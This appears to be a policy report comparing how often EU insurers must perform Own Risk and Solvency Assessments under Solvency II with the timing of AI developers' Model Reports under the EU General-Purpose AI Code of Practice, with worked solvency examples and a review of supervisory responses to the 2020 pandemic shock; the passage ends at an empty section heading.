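# How often insurers and AI developers must report on their risks: yearly and event-triggered ORSAs compared with Model Reports under the EU Code of Practice

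## What are an insurer's ORSA and an AI developer's Model Report, and what can set their timing?

An Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) is an insurer's own examination of its risks and the capital it needs to withstand them. EU law requires insurers to perform ORSAs and send the results to their national supervisor. In a Model Report, the developer of a very capable AI model explains what severe risks that model poses and why the developer considers them acceptable. The developer sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Developers who have signed the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary set of rules from July 2025, commit to writing these reports.

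With both ORSAs and Model Reports, a firm assesses its own risks and gives the result to a supervisor, because the supervisor rarely knows those risks as well as the firm does. But an assessment describes the firm or the model at one moment, and it goes out of date. European insurers have worked since 2016, including through a pandemic, under rules that require assessments both on a schedule and when their risks change significantly. The AI developers' rules are little more than a year old. The question is which reporting timetable suits AI capabilities that can change within months, and how much of the insurers' experience applies to AI developers.

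### What an insurer assesses

Solvency II is the EU's common rulebook for insurers. According to LexisNexis' *EU Solvency II*, it took effect on 1 January 2016 and covers capital, authorisation, corporate governance, reporting to supervisors, public disclosure and risk management. Its central number is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), the amount of capital an insurer must hold against its risks. An insurer calculates its SCR with either a standard formula or its own full or partial internal model.

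The ORSA sits beside that calculation. Under Article 45 of the Solvency II directive, reproduced on EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment* page, an insurer has to assess at least the following:

- its overall solvency needs, given its particular risks, the risk limits it has approved and its business strategy;
- whether it complies continuously with the legal capital requirements and with the rules on technical provisions (the money it sets aside for future claims);
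- how significantly its risks deviate from the assumptions behind its SCR.

Suppose nearly all of an insurer's customers own houses in one river valley. If the standard formula assumes that flood risk is spread more widely than this, the comparison with the SCR's assumptions should show the difference. The assessment of overall solvency needs should then produce the insurer's own estimate of the capital it would want before a bad flood. The compliance check tests whether the insurer would still meet its SCR in later years if it kept selling policies in the valley.

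EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, writes guidelines on how national supervisors should apply these rules. Supervisors must make every effort to comply and must give EIOPA their reasons if they do not. EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* focus on what the assessment should achieve and leave the method largely to the insurer. They are stricter about scope, since the board should know about every material risk, including those left out of the SCR calculation and those that cannot be quantified. The insurer should quantify the capital it needs for all of these risks, describe any other means of addressing them, and run stress tests where appropriate.

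EIOPA expects the insurer's board (in the legal wording, the "administrative, management or supervisory body") to steer how staff carry out the assessment, challenge the results and approve them. The board also approves a written ORSA policy, which sets out the method, the frequency, and the circumstances that would call for an ORSA outside the usual schedule. For each ORSA, the insurer keeps a record, an internal report and a report for the supervisor.

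An ORSA does not set a capital requirement. If the river-valley insurer concludes that it needs more capital than its SCR, its legal requirement does not change. A supervisor who wants to raise the requirement has to use other provisions, such as the directive's rules on capital add-ons. The Society of Actuaries in Ireland's *Report of the ORSA Working Party* (2012) supports this reading by quoting the directive's introduction, which describes the assessment as a regular part of business strategy. The separation probably also encourages honesty, since an insurer that admits to an awkward risk does not automatically raise its own capital requirement.

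Directive (EU) 2025/2 will add the macroeconomic situation and the insurer's ability to pay policyholders on time, even under stress, to the subjects an ORSA must cover. Supervisors will also be able to ask many insurers, if they give reasons, how their activities might become a source of systemic risk. Both changes take effect on 30 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update*. Until then, the items listed in Article 45 all concern danger to the insurer, and through it to its policyholders, whereas an AI developer's Model Report mainly concerns danger to people other than the developer.

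### Which AI models carry "systemic risk"

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also uses the term "systemic risk", which in finance means the risk of a chain of failures across the system. The European Commission explains the Act's term as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Act's own definition covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

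Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model falls into this category if suitable technical tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Developers may contest this presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

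Counting arithmetic operations is a crude way to measure danger, but it helps with timing because a developer can estimate the count before anyone has tested what the finished model can do. However, the threshold does not adjust as the technology advances. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The European Commission can change the threshold and describes it as under review in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

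### What the Code adds to the law

Since 2 August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have been legally required to notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and some of these requests were about safety, security and the monitoring of models already on the market.

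The duty to "assess and mitigate" leaves open how often and in how much detail to do so, and when to tell the AI Office. The Code sets these details for companies that choose to accept it. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Model Report comes from the Safety and Security chapter, the only one that concerns models with systemic risk.

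Signing the Code is voluntary because developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires a developer who follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

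Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The Commission's list had 21 names on 9 September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Commission says that this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, so not every company on the list will produce Model Reports.

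### The Framework and the Model Report

Signatories of the safety chapter write two main documents, and the difference between them affects their timing. The Framework covers the whole company. It describes how the developer assesses and limits severe risks across all its models, including what level of risk it accepts and why, what protections it would need at each level, who is responsible, and how it will keep the Framework up to date. For each risk that the developer has divided into tiers, the Framework must also include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The AI Office gets the Framework unredacted.

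artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the contents of a Model Report as the identification and analysis of risks, the measures against them, the model's behaviour, the results of external evaluations, and any material changes in the risks. Broadly, the Framework contains the developer's rules for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the Model Report shows how the developer applied them to a particular model. A company with several advanced models on the EU market keeps one Framework for all of them but reports on risk separately for each.

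The match with insurance is therefore imperfect. An insurer's ORSA policy resembles a Framework because it sets the method and occasions for assessment in advance. The ORSA's results resemble a Model Report because the supervisor reads them to learn about current risk. But an ORSA covers the whole company, so a risky new insurance product is one of many contributors to the risk it assesses.

Insurers and AI developers also differ in what protects people between reports. An insurer holds at least the capital required under the SCR, which can absorb losses that the last ORSA did not foresee. The Code contains no comparable legal minimum. A developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and must justify them and apply them with a safety margin that allows for, among other things, capabilities that emerge after the assessment. If the margin is too small, there is no reserve to draw on,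 so an out-of-date Model Report is potentially more serious than an out-of-date ORSA.

### Three kinds of timing rule

A **calendar deadline** requires a report after a fixed period, whatever has happened. For example, a car owner must take the car for a periodic roadworthiness test even if nothing seems wrong with it. Everybody knows the date in advance, and an authority can easily spot a missing test. But if a brake starts to fail a week after the car passes its test, the deadline doesn't require another check until the next test is due.

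An **event trigger** is a duty to assess or report because something specified has happened. For example, a driver who hits another car has to tell the insurance company without waiting for the policy's renewal date. Event-triggered reports follow the risk much more closely than scheduled ones, provided that somebody notices the event and judges it serious enough to count. The party making that judgement is usually the one that least wants to report. An authority that receives no report also cannot tell whether there was no such event or someone failed to report it.

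A **pre-release requirement** is a duty that a company must meet before it may release a model or a change to a model. Similarly, a car manufacturer needs official approval for a new type of car before selling it. Under such a requirement, a company has a strong reason to finish the work because it can't start selling until it does. But the requirement applies only at release, so one of the other rules has to cover later changes in the world.

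An insurer's ORSA has a calendar deadline and an event trigger. Article 45 doesn't require insurers to complete an ORSA before offering a new policy, although EIOPA expects them to use the results when they design products. Signatories of the Code must produce a Model Report before releasing a model, and they have further duties afterwards that depend on both events and the calendar.

### Where the delay comes from

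Before a supervisor learns of a change in risk, someone in the company has to notice the change, and the company then has to assess what it means and submit the result. The total delay is the time these three steps take together.

In an invented example, an insurer's risks change on 1 March, its staff notice on 15 March, the board approves a new assessment on 30 April, and the supervisor receives it on 14 May. Noticing takes 14 days, assessing 46 and submitting 14, for a total of 74 days. Halving the time allowed for submission would save only one week, so a single deadline in a legal text can mislead. The date from which a deadline is counted also matters. The Code's time limit for giving the AI Office an updated Framework, for example, runs from the day the developer confirms the update, so it doesn't limit the time the developer spends noticing the problem or revising the document.

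Insurers and AI developers differ most in how changes in their risks get noticed. When share prices collapse or a pandemic begins, the insurer and its supervisor both learn of it from the news, and the supervisor can ask for an assessment. A jump in the abilities of an unreleased AI model may be visible only to the company that trained it, and only after the company runs the right test. The Code therefore requires each developer to name "trigger points" in its Framework, at which it will run lighter evaluations. These points can depend on elapsed time, the computing power used in training, the stage of development or the number of people with access. Their spacing largely determines how long a new capability can go unnoticed, and the AI Office cannot ask about a change that the developer has not yet found.

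## When must an insurer carry out an ORSA?

Article 45(5) of the Solvency II directive requires insurers to carry out an ORSA regularly, and also without delay after any significant change in their risk profile, meaning the kinds and amounts of risk they carry. The directive does not yet define "regularly", but under EIOPA's Guideline 14 an insurer should perform the ORSA at least annually. A national supervisor may decline to follow this guideline if it gives its reasons.

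Under Article 312 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015), which binds insurers directly in every member state, an insurer must submit its ORSA report to the supervisor within two weeks of concluding the assessment. The same article requires the insurer's annual figures within 14 weeks of the end of its financial year, a date the insurer cannot easily move. The ORSA deadline depends instead on when the insurer finishes its assessment, and the article does not define when an assessment is concluded. The most natural reading is the day the board approves the results, since under EIOPA's Guideline 6 the insurer passes them to its staff once the board has approved them.

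In its explanation of Guideline 14, EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) calls an ORSA that follows a significant change a "non-regular ORSA" and states that the insurer has to perform it "immediately". Neither "immediately" nor the directive's "without any delay" is defined as a number of days, so an insurer that takes three months has not automatically missed a deadline. A supervisor who finds this too slow has to argue that the insurer could reasonably have finished sooner.

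### The insurer's own ORSA policy

Guideline 4 leaves much of the timetable to the insurer. The insurer's board-approved ORSA policy sets the frequency and names the triggers for a non-regular ORSA. In the policy, the insurer must also justify that frequency as adequate, based on its risk profile and how much its overall solvency needs vary relative to its capital. The policy separately sets how often the insurer runs stress tests, which estimate what a bad event would cost. An insurer could run stress tests every quarter and a full ORSA once a year.

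A year is the longest interval that Guideline 14 allows between ORSAs, so an insurer has to show in its policy that a year is short enough in its case. Suppose two hypothetical insurers each estimate their overall solvency needs at €200 million. The first has own funds (broadly, its assets minus its liabilities) of €400 million, and its needs typically change by €20 million over a year. Its €200 million surplus is ten times that change, so a yearly ORSA is easy to defend.

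The second insurer has own funds of only €230 million, and its needs typically move by €40 million over a year. A typical upward movement would use up its whole surplus of €30 million before the next yearly ORSA. If the movements are random and independent from month to month, their typical size grows with the square root of time:

- over six months, €40 million × √0.5 ≈ €28 million;
- over three months, €40 million × √0.25 = €20 million.

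A half-yearly ORSA would leave this insurer almost no margin, and a quarterly one would leave it about €10 million. The insurer could also raise more capital and keep the yearly schedule, because the guideline compares the volatility with the capital available. Real losses are less evenly spread over time than this calculation assumes. One storm can cause a year's worth of losses in one night, and no fixed schedule would help much with that.

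### Which changes call for a non-regular ORSA

Neither the directive nor the guidelines contain a threshold for a "significant" change. EIOPA gives these examples:

- the start of a new line of business;
- major amendments to the risk limits that the board has approved;
- major amendments to reinsurance, the cover that an insurer buys for its own losses;
- changes to an internal model;
- portfolio transfers, in which a block of policies moves from one insurer to another;
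- major changes to the mix of assets.

An insurer decides on or agrees to almost everything on this list, so its managers know about it in advance and can usually plan the assessment around it. The list does not include a share price crash or a pandemic.

EIOPA recognises that external factors can change a risk profile, and it expects insurers to use their experience from stress tests and scenario analyses to determine whether these could have a significant effect. Elsewhere in the same document, it mentions changes in the economy, the law, taxation and the insurance market, as well as technical developments that affect the risks an insurer has taken on. An insurer therefore has to do some of the work before a shock. If last year's stress test showed that a 30% fall in share prices would remove a fifth of its own funds, its staff can start from that result when such a fall happens.

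A reverse stress test is especially useful for choosing a trigger. It starts from an outcome the insurer could not tolerate, such as a breach of its SCR, and works backwards to the events that would cause it. If a 45% fall in share prices would cause a breach, the insurer might make a 25% fall a trigger in its ORSA policy, so that its board still has time to sell shares or raise capital if the market keeps falling.

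### Turning triggers into numbers

An insurer can define many triggers by its solvency ratio, which is its eligible own funds divided by its SCR. An insurer with own funds of €380 million and an SCR of €200 million has a ratio of 190%. If a market fall costs it €60 million and its SCR stays the same, the ratio drops to 320/200, or 160%. That is still far above the legal minimum of 100%, but it is a fall of 30 percentage points. A policy that required a non-regular ORSA after a fall of 25 points would require one here, whereas a policy with a trigger only at 150% would not.

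The table shows how an insurer might put numbers on other changes. All the thresholds are invented, since EIOPA's guidelines contain none.

| Change | Possible trigger in the ORSA policy |
| --- | --- |
| New line of business | Planned premiums exceed 5% of the insurer's total within two years |
| Portfolio transfer or acquisition | The SCR changes by more than 10% |
| New reinsurance terms | The loss the insurer would bear from one severe storm rises by more than 20% |
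| Different mix of assets | More than 10% of investments move into another asset class within a year |
| Market shock | The solvency ratio falls by 25 points since the last ORSA, or drops below 150% |

A numerical trigger makes it harder for managers to argue that a change is too small to matter, and it gives a supervisor something to check afterwards. But an insurer that relied on the solvency ratio alone would miss some changes that Article 45(5) covers. If the insurer above expanded into a new country and raised capital to match, its own funds might rise to €570 million and its SCR to €300 million. The ratio would still be 190%, even though a third of the SCR came from the new business. The ratio also leaves out risks that the ORSA is supposed to cover but the SCR does not measure, such as damage to the insurer's reputation. So an insurer also needs some triggers that describe events in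 words.

### Updating only part of an ORSA

A partial update can be enough if the change has not happened yet. EIOPA states that before an insurer makes a major decision that may materially affect its risks or own funds, it needs to consider the decision through the ORSA. This does not necessarily require a full ORSA. The insurer can work out how the decision would change the result of its last assessment of overall solvency needs and affect its regulatory capital requirements.

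This is fairly close to the pre-release requirement for AI developers, but it is weaker. It appears in the explanatory text, which does not require the insurer to send this preliminary work to the supervisor or wait for an answer.

The rule is stricter once a significant change has happened. Article 45(5) requires the same assessment after such a change as on the regular schedule, and EIOPA's explanation of non-regular ORSAs does not repeat the allowance for a partial update. A partial update would be hard to justify anyway, because an insurer's overall solvency needs depend on how all its risks combine. For example, a new portfolio of flood insurance adds little to the capital a life insurer needs, but a lot to the capital needed by an insurer that already covers houses in the same valley.

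However, EIOPA does not require the insurer to repeat work it has already done in another context, and the insurer's records may refer to existing documents. To compare its risk profile with the SCR's assumptions, an insurer may start with a qualitative analysis and stop there if it finds no significant deviation. This probably means that a non-regular ORSA has to cover every required subject but can carry forward the parts unaffected by the change. An insurer that had just sold most of its shares would recalculate its market risk but could reuse its autumn work on storm claims if that was still valid.

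### Why the regular ORSA is yearly

EIOPA does not explain why the minimum frequency is once a year. The most likely reason is that much of an insurer's other work follows a yearly cycle. The regular ORSA must normally use the same reference date as the SCR calculation, so that both describe the same balance sheet. EIOPA accepts a different date if the risk profile has not changed materially between the two dates.

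Business planning also affects when insurers carry out the ORSA. An insurer must project its capital needs over at least its business planning period, which is often several years, and test a range of scenarios when it writes or revises a plan. Under Guideline 13, it should take the results into account when it manages its capital, plans its business and designs its products. The board can use an ORSA it receives in autumn to change next year's premiums, dividends and reinsurance, but by February it would already have made those decisions.

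A full ORSA is also expensive because it needs contributions from across the company. None of these reasons for a yearly schedule depends on how quickly the insurer's risks change. The schedule suits the company's planning, and the duty to act after a significant change has to cover faster changes in risk. For instance, when managers revise the business plan mid-year, they have to reflect the revision in the ORSA, and a large enough revision would call for a non-regular ORSA.

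### An acquisition between two regular ORSAs

This invented example uses the rules in force before 30 January 2027. A home and motor insurer performs its regular ORSA each autumn. On 16 October 2025 its board approves the assessment, which uses the balance sheet of 31 December 2024, and the insurer must send the report to its supervisor by 30 October. The insurer has own funds of €600 million and an SCR of €300 million, so its solvency ratio is 200%. The board has set 150% as the lowest ratio it will accept. The insurer's ORSA policy requires a non-regular ORSA if an acquisition changes the SCR by more than 10%.

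On 10 February 2026 the board considers buying a smaller competitor for €150 million and merging it into the company. Before deciding, it asks for an update of the October results. The competitor's assets exceed its liabilities by €100 million, and its business would add €90 million to the SCR. Solvency II gives no credit for the remaining €50 million, which pays for things like the competitor's name and customer relationships. The projected ratio is:

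(600 − 150 + 100) / (300 + 90) = 550 / 390 ≈ 141%

Since this is below 150%, the board makes the bid on condition that the company also borrows €50 million through long-term debt that counts as own funds. This would raise the ratio to 600/390, or about 154%. The board has not yet performed a non-regular ORSA. It has used its last ORSA to examine a decision, as EIOPA expects.

The purchase and the merger take effect on 15 April 2026. The SCR rises by 30%, well past the trigger in the policy, so a non-regular ORSA is due without delay. The insurer's actuaries now have full access to the competitor's claims files and find that its old motor claims will cost €20 million more than expected. The actual ratio is therefore 580/390, or about 149%. The board approves the new assessment on 10 June, cancels a planned dividend, and has until 24 June to submit the report.

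The supervisor receives the result no later than 70 days after the purchase. Without the duty to reassess its risks after a significant change, the company would next have done so in its regular autumn assessment. If the board had approved that assessment on 15 October and the company had sent the report on 29 October, the last permitted day, the supervisor would have waited 197 days, and the company might already have paid the dividend.

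The buyer probably still has to carry out its regular ORSA in autumn 2026. EIOPA's guidelines do not state that a non-regular ORSA restarts the yearly period, and skipping the autumn assessment would break the ORSA's link with the SCR calculation and with planning for 2027. If the competitor had remained a separate subsidiary, the buyer would also have had to cover the subsidiary's material risks in an ORSA for the whole group.

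### What changes on 30 January 2027

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) adds the yearly minimum to Article 45(5), which will require insurers to perform the assessment "annually, and without any delay following any significant change in their risk profile". This will change little in practice for most insurers, because they already follow Guideline 14. But supervisors will no longer be able to opt out of the yearly minimum.

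The amended article then makes an exception to this minimum. Two groups of insurers may perform the ORSA at least every two years:

- insurers classified as small and non-complex;
- captive insurers, which an industrial or commercial group owns in order to insure its own risks, if they meet two conditions. They may insure only companies in the group and people covered by its group policies, and the business covering people must stay below 5% of technical provisions. They also may not have any compulsory third-party liability insurance among the contracts they cover.

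When EIOPA consulted on the draft guidelines, stakeholders worried that the ORSA could overburden small and medium-sized insurers. In its 2015 report, EIOPA answered that it wanted the rules to leave room for proportionality, but it kept the requirement that every insurer carry out an ORSA at least once a year. Under the new directive, an insurer that meets the criteria for a small and non-complex undertaking notifies its supervisor and is classified as one unless the supervisor objects within a limited period. Insurers that have simple businesses but do not meet the criteria can ask their supervisor to let them use the lighter rules, according to Mondaq.

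An insurer on the two-year schedule must still carry out a non-regular ORSA without delay after a significant change. The European Parliament and Council added that it must be able to identify, monitor and report its risks continuously. The supervisor can require more frequent assessments if the insurer's circumstances call for them. The directive's introduction lists grounds for withdrawing the lighter treatment, including a breach or risk of breach of the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) and a material change in the risk profile.

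The trigger matters much more on a two-year schedule. If the new rule had already applied and the insurer in the example had been small enough to qualify, its next regular ORSA would have been due in October 2027, 18 months after the purchase.

Most insurers must review their written policies at least annually and adapt them after any significant change in the area concerned, but the directive also lets small and non-complex insurers go up to five years between reviews unless the supervisor decides otherwise. EIOPA treats the ORSA policy as part of the written risk-management policy, so a small insurer could have a list of ORSA triggers that nobody has formally reviewed for several years. This seems a poor place to save effort, since reviewing a page of triggers takes much less work than performing an ORSA.

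The reform will also require insurers to consider at least interest rates, market indices, inflation, their connections with other financial firms, and mass events such as pandemics when they analyse the economic situation. EIOPA's 2015 examples omit these kinds of external change, and an insurer could use the same analysis to write ORSA triggers for them. Insurers with material exposure to climate change will also have to analyse long-term climate scenarios as part of the ORSA, "within appropriate intervals", though small and non-complex insurers will be exempt.

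The directive also introduces new deadlines for regular reporting, such as 16 weeks after the end of the financial year for annual information, but the article that contains them does not mention the ORSA report. The European Commission has separately amended its delegated regulation from the same date, so the two-week rule described here, which comes from the 2015 text, may need checking against the amended version. According to the directive's introduction, the Commission should also be able to extend reporting deadlines after health emergencies, natural catastrophes and other extreme events, when supervisors would most want new information.

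### EIOPA's plan to shorten its guidelines

While the directive was adding the yearly minimum to the law, EIOPA set out to shorten its guidance. On 15 April 2026 it opened a consultation on 13 sets of guidelines, including those on the ORSA, as part of an effort to cut their length by at least 25% where possible (EIOPA, 2026). The 13 sets contain 294 guidelines, of which about 83 (28%) would be deleted, according to Hadjistyllis (2026) in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*. He reports that EIOPA considers these either redundant under the revised rules or already embedded in practice. He mentions deletions among the ORSA guidelines but doesn't identify them.

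The law firm Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that the changes are not intended to lower supervisors' expectations. But the Actuarial Association of Europe, in its response *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), argues that supervisors may follow a practice consistently because a guideline describes it, and that the practice may fade once the text is removed and experienced staff have left. The association made this point about the consultation in general and had no comments on the ORSA guidelines.

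Insurance Europe, the industry federation, doubts in its *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) that deleting guidelines will save much work where the underlying legal duty remains. It asks EIOPA to keep it clear how the ORSA fits into strategic decisions. This is a surprisingly mild request, since insurers bear the cost, and it suggests that at least some of them find the guidance useful.

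The consultation closed on 8 July, and the shortened guidelines are due to apply from 30 January 2027. In July the web page of EIOPA's *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) listed the consultation paper but no final version. Chaves Anjos reports in *Da simplificação à governação da capacidade* that EIOPA, in a publication on 28 September, counted 25 revised sets of guidelines, about a third shorter than before. EIOPA had streamlined only nine sets before the April consultation, so the 25 probably include at least some of the 13. It is unclear from her article whether the ORSA guidelines are among the 25.

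Losing Guideline 14 would hardly matter, since the amended Article 45(5) contains the same yearly minimum. Guideline 4 would be harder to replace. The directive requires insurers to have a written risk management policy, but it is under Guideline 4 that the ORSA policy should justify how often the ORSA is performed and name its triggers in advance. Without a list of triggers, an insurer would still have to perform a non-regular ORSA after a significant change, but its managers would decide what counts as significant after the change, when they might have reasons to prefer a high threshold.

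## Did event-triggered ORSAs work in the pandemic and later shocks?

Event-triggered ORSAs worked only in part. When share prices collapsed in March 2020, supervisors soon had new figures from insurers, but mainly from special reporting that the supervisors had ordered. It is much less clear how many insurers performed a non-regular ORSA, or how quickly.

### What supervisors asked for in spring 2020

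The main European share indices fell by about a third or more between 19 February and 18 March 2020. Because everyone could see the fall as it happened, the pandemic is poor evidence of how well insurers detect less visible changes.

EIOPA issued its first statement on 17 March and recommendations on reporting deadlines three days later, according to a list kept by Osservatorio sulle fonti. In the first statement, according to JD Supra's summary, EIOPA reminded insurers to hold enough own funds to cover their SCR continuously and promised to request only the information it needed to assess the effects of the crisis. Fontana, in *EIOPA will be flexible in its reporting requirements because of COVID-19*, adds that EIOPA asked national authorities to be flexible about insurers' reports for the end of 2019. This was sensible, since those reports described insurers' positions before the pandemic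 and insurers had more urgent work.

On 20 March, EIOPA also recommended that insurers re-estimate their SCR at the end of each quarter, instead of only the usual minimum of once a year. Banque de France (2020) told French insurers that the quarterly estimates would measure the effect of COVID-19 and would run from the first quarter through at least the third. In July, EIOPA (2020) ended the extra time for reports but still expected insurers to calculate or estimate their SCR each quarter until the end of December.

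An old SCR could make an insurer's solvency ratio misleading. Suppose an insurer's own funds have dropped to €320 million and its last SCR was €200 million. Its solvency ratio appears to be 160%. But the shares it holds are now worth less, so a further fall would cost it less, and a new estimate might put the SCR at €185 million. The ratio would then be 173%. If an insurer's bonds had become riskier, the new estimate could instead be higher than the old SCR.

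National supervisors added their own requests. On 1 April, in *Insurance* (2020), the National Bank of Belgium announced a new COVID-19 report for insurers and postponed several others. *NBB Insurance Stress Test 2020* reports that the bank also cancelled that year's stress test for insurance groups. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Survey on how Solvency II measures worked during COVID-19* (2021), which covered 14 member states, found that at least one supervisor went much further, requiring every insurer to report stress test results weekly from 15 March to 17 June. Each insurer had to calculate its current solvency ratio and what the ratio would be if share prices fell by another 15% and interest rates moved by a quarter of a percentage point.

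These weekly tests covered far less than an ORSA, leaving out strategy, reputation and most insurance risks. But they gave the supervisor about 13 readings in three months, whereas a full ORSA might have given it one.

Supervisors also made their most urgent decision of that spring without waiting for ORSAs. On 3 April the French supervisor, ACPR (2020), asked insurers not to pay dividends. It argued that falling markets, customers' difficulties and rising claims in some lines of business could greatly affect insurers' balance sheets. The ACPR was already monitoring insurers closely and still considered the sector solid.

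### When insurers reassessed their risks

The Belgian supervisor asked all insurers for a specific ORSA before the end of 2020, covering their solvency, liquidity and ability to keep operating, according to the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Consultation paper on the Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021). A National Bank of Belgium communication on COVID-19 scenario analyses is dated 28 July 2020. If this was the request, insurers had up to five months to respond.

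The French supervisor instead gave insurers more time for their ORSA report so that they could include the effects of the pandemic. The guide *COVID-19 Enjeux réglementaires et premiers impacts pour le secteur de l'assurance* gives 31 December 2020 as the deadline. A French insurer that waited until the last day would have reported 288 days after the market low of 18 March. In effect, France let insurers largely replace a non-regular ORSA with a later regular one.

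This was reasonable if the insurer had plenty of capital and the supervisor was receiving other figures. But postponing the regular report does not suspend the duty to reassess after a significant change, so an insurer that the pandemic had hit hard should have reassessed its risks much sooner.

The consultancy Milliman predicted that many companies planning to take an ORSA to their boards late in the year would have to do one earlier. The actuaries' association expected the pandemic to be a material change for "many undertakings". Neither gave a number, and the association's survey has no figures on how many insurers performed a non-regular ORSA or how long it took them. In its July 2021 statement on the subject, EIOPA wrote that it expected most insurers to "have captured such a scenario" in their ORSA by then. EIOPA gave no count either, and insurers could have met this expectation with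 their regular ORSAs of autumn 2020.

### EIOPA's 2021 statement

EIOPA addressed its *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021) to national supervisors. It adopted the statement on 16 June 2021 and published it on 19 July, 16 months after the crash. The statement contains recommendations, with no findings about how insurers had reacted. EIOPA wanted insurers to:

- assess continuously whether they needed a non-regular ORSA;
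- test several degrees of severity for the pandemic, in most cases over at least three years;
- record the main sources of uncertainty, such as future premiums, claims and investment income;
- prepare countermeasures if a scenario showed that they might breach the SCR within three months or fall below their own target.

EIOPA also gave examples of material changes, such as those in market or credit risk, in the results of business lines that the pandemic had affected, and in products or plans. These filled a gap, because nearly all of its 2015 examples were decisions by the insurer itself.

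EIOPA had been firmer in its draft, where it wrote that the situation "should trigger an ad-hoc/non-regular ORSA" if the pandemic materially affected an insurer's risk profile, especially if the regular ORSA had not allowed the insurer to take the effects into account. The final version omits this sentence. The legal duty in Article 45(5) remained the same, and by mid-2021 most insurers had probably been through a regular ORSA since the crash. But the draft would have been more useful to a supervisor who wanted to challenge an insurer's decision to wait.

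In 2021, EIOPA accepted that an insurer might focus a non-regular ORSA on particular areas, such as whether it still met its SCR. EIOPA's 2015 explanation had not provided for a partial ORSA after a significant change. The Actuarial Association of Europe welcomed the change but pointed out that a short update might not cover every measure of risk that EIOPA wanted insurers to review. It also warned that the board might not be able to steer an assessment done in reaction to events as it would a scheduled one.

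A partial ORSA seems acceptable when speed matters. In the first weeks of a crisis, a board needs to know whether the company can still pay claims, and it can wait longer for an analysis of its other risks. The insurer might never complete the remaining work, so a supervisor could accept a partial ORSA on condition that a full one follows by a fixed date.

### Assessing risk in the middle of a shock

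An assessment during a crash uses figures that may be wrong a month later. Suppose an insurer has own funds of €380 million, including €160 million of shares, and an SCR of €200 million, held constant here for simplicity. If its shares lose 35%, its own funds fall by €56 million and its solvency ratio drops from 190% to 162%. If prices then recover to 15% below their starting level, the ratio rises to 178%. A board that used the lowest prices might sell shares just before the recovery.

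French figures suggest that this was a real danger in 2020. Markets recovered after the first lockdown, and ACPR (2021) found that French insurers' asset mix at the end of the year differed little from a year earlier. Their investments were worth €2,711 billion at the end of 2019, €2,666 billion in mid-2020 and €2,743 billion at the end of 2020. The value of shares swung much more than these totals, which cover all investments.

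French insurers' average solvency ratio had not returned to its pre-crisis level by the end of 2020. Faugère (2021), in *Présentation du rapport annuel de l'Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution*, put the average at 267% going into the crisis, and ACPR (2021) put it at 242% at the end of 2020, a fall of 25 points if both figures cover the same insurers. The ACPR attributed some of the pressure on the ratio to low interest rates. An insurer that treated the whole shock as temporary would therefore also have been wrong.

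The actuaries' association also asked EIOPA how to choose suitable stress tests for a company already under stress. If an insurer usually tests a 35% fall in share prices and applies the same test after a 35% fall, it is testing a total fall of about 58% (1 − 0.65 × 0.65). An alarmed board might then take drastic action over a very unlikely outcome. But a smaller stress could be too mild if the crisis got worse.

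Even an SCR calculated with current share prices can depend on an outdated profit forecast. Insurers may reduce the SCR to reflect the tax they would save after a large loss, and this reduction depends partly on the profits they expect to make. The Actuarial Association of Europe reported that quarterly recalculations of the reduction were questionable when insurers had not yet updated their business plans for the crisis.

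An insurer close to its SCR still needs to act while prices are unstable, so it can't wait for calm markets. Estimating the ratio as a range and repeating the calculation works better. The insurer in the example could tell its board that its ratio is probably between 160% and 180%, decide in advance what it will do if the ratio drops below 150%, and update the estimate every week. It can do a fuller ORSA once it has a realistic new business plan.

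### Who decides whether a change is significant

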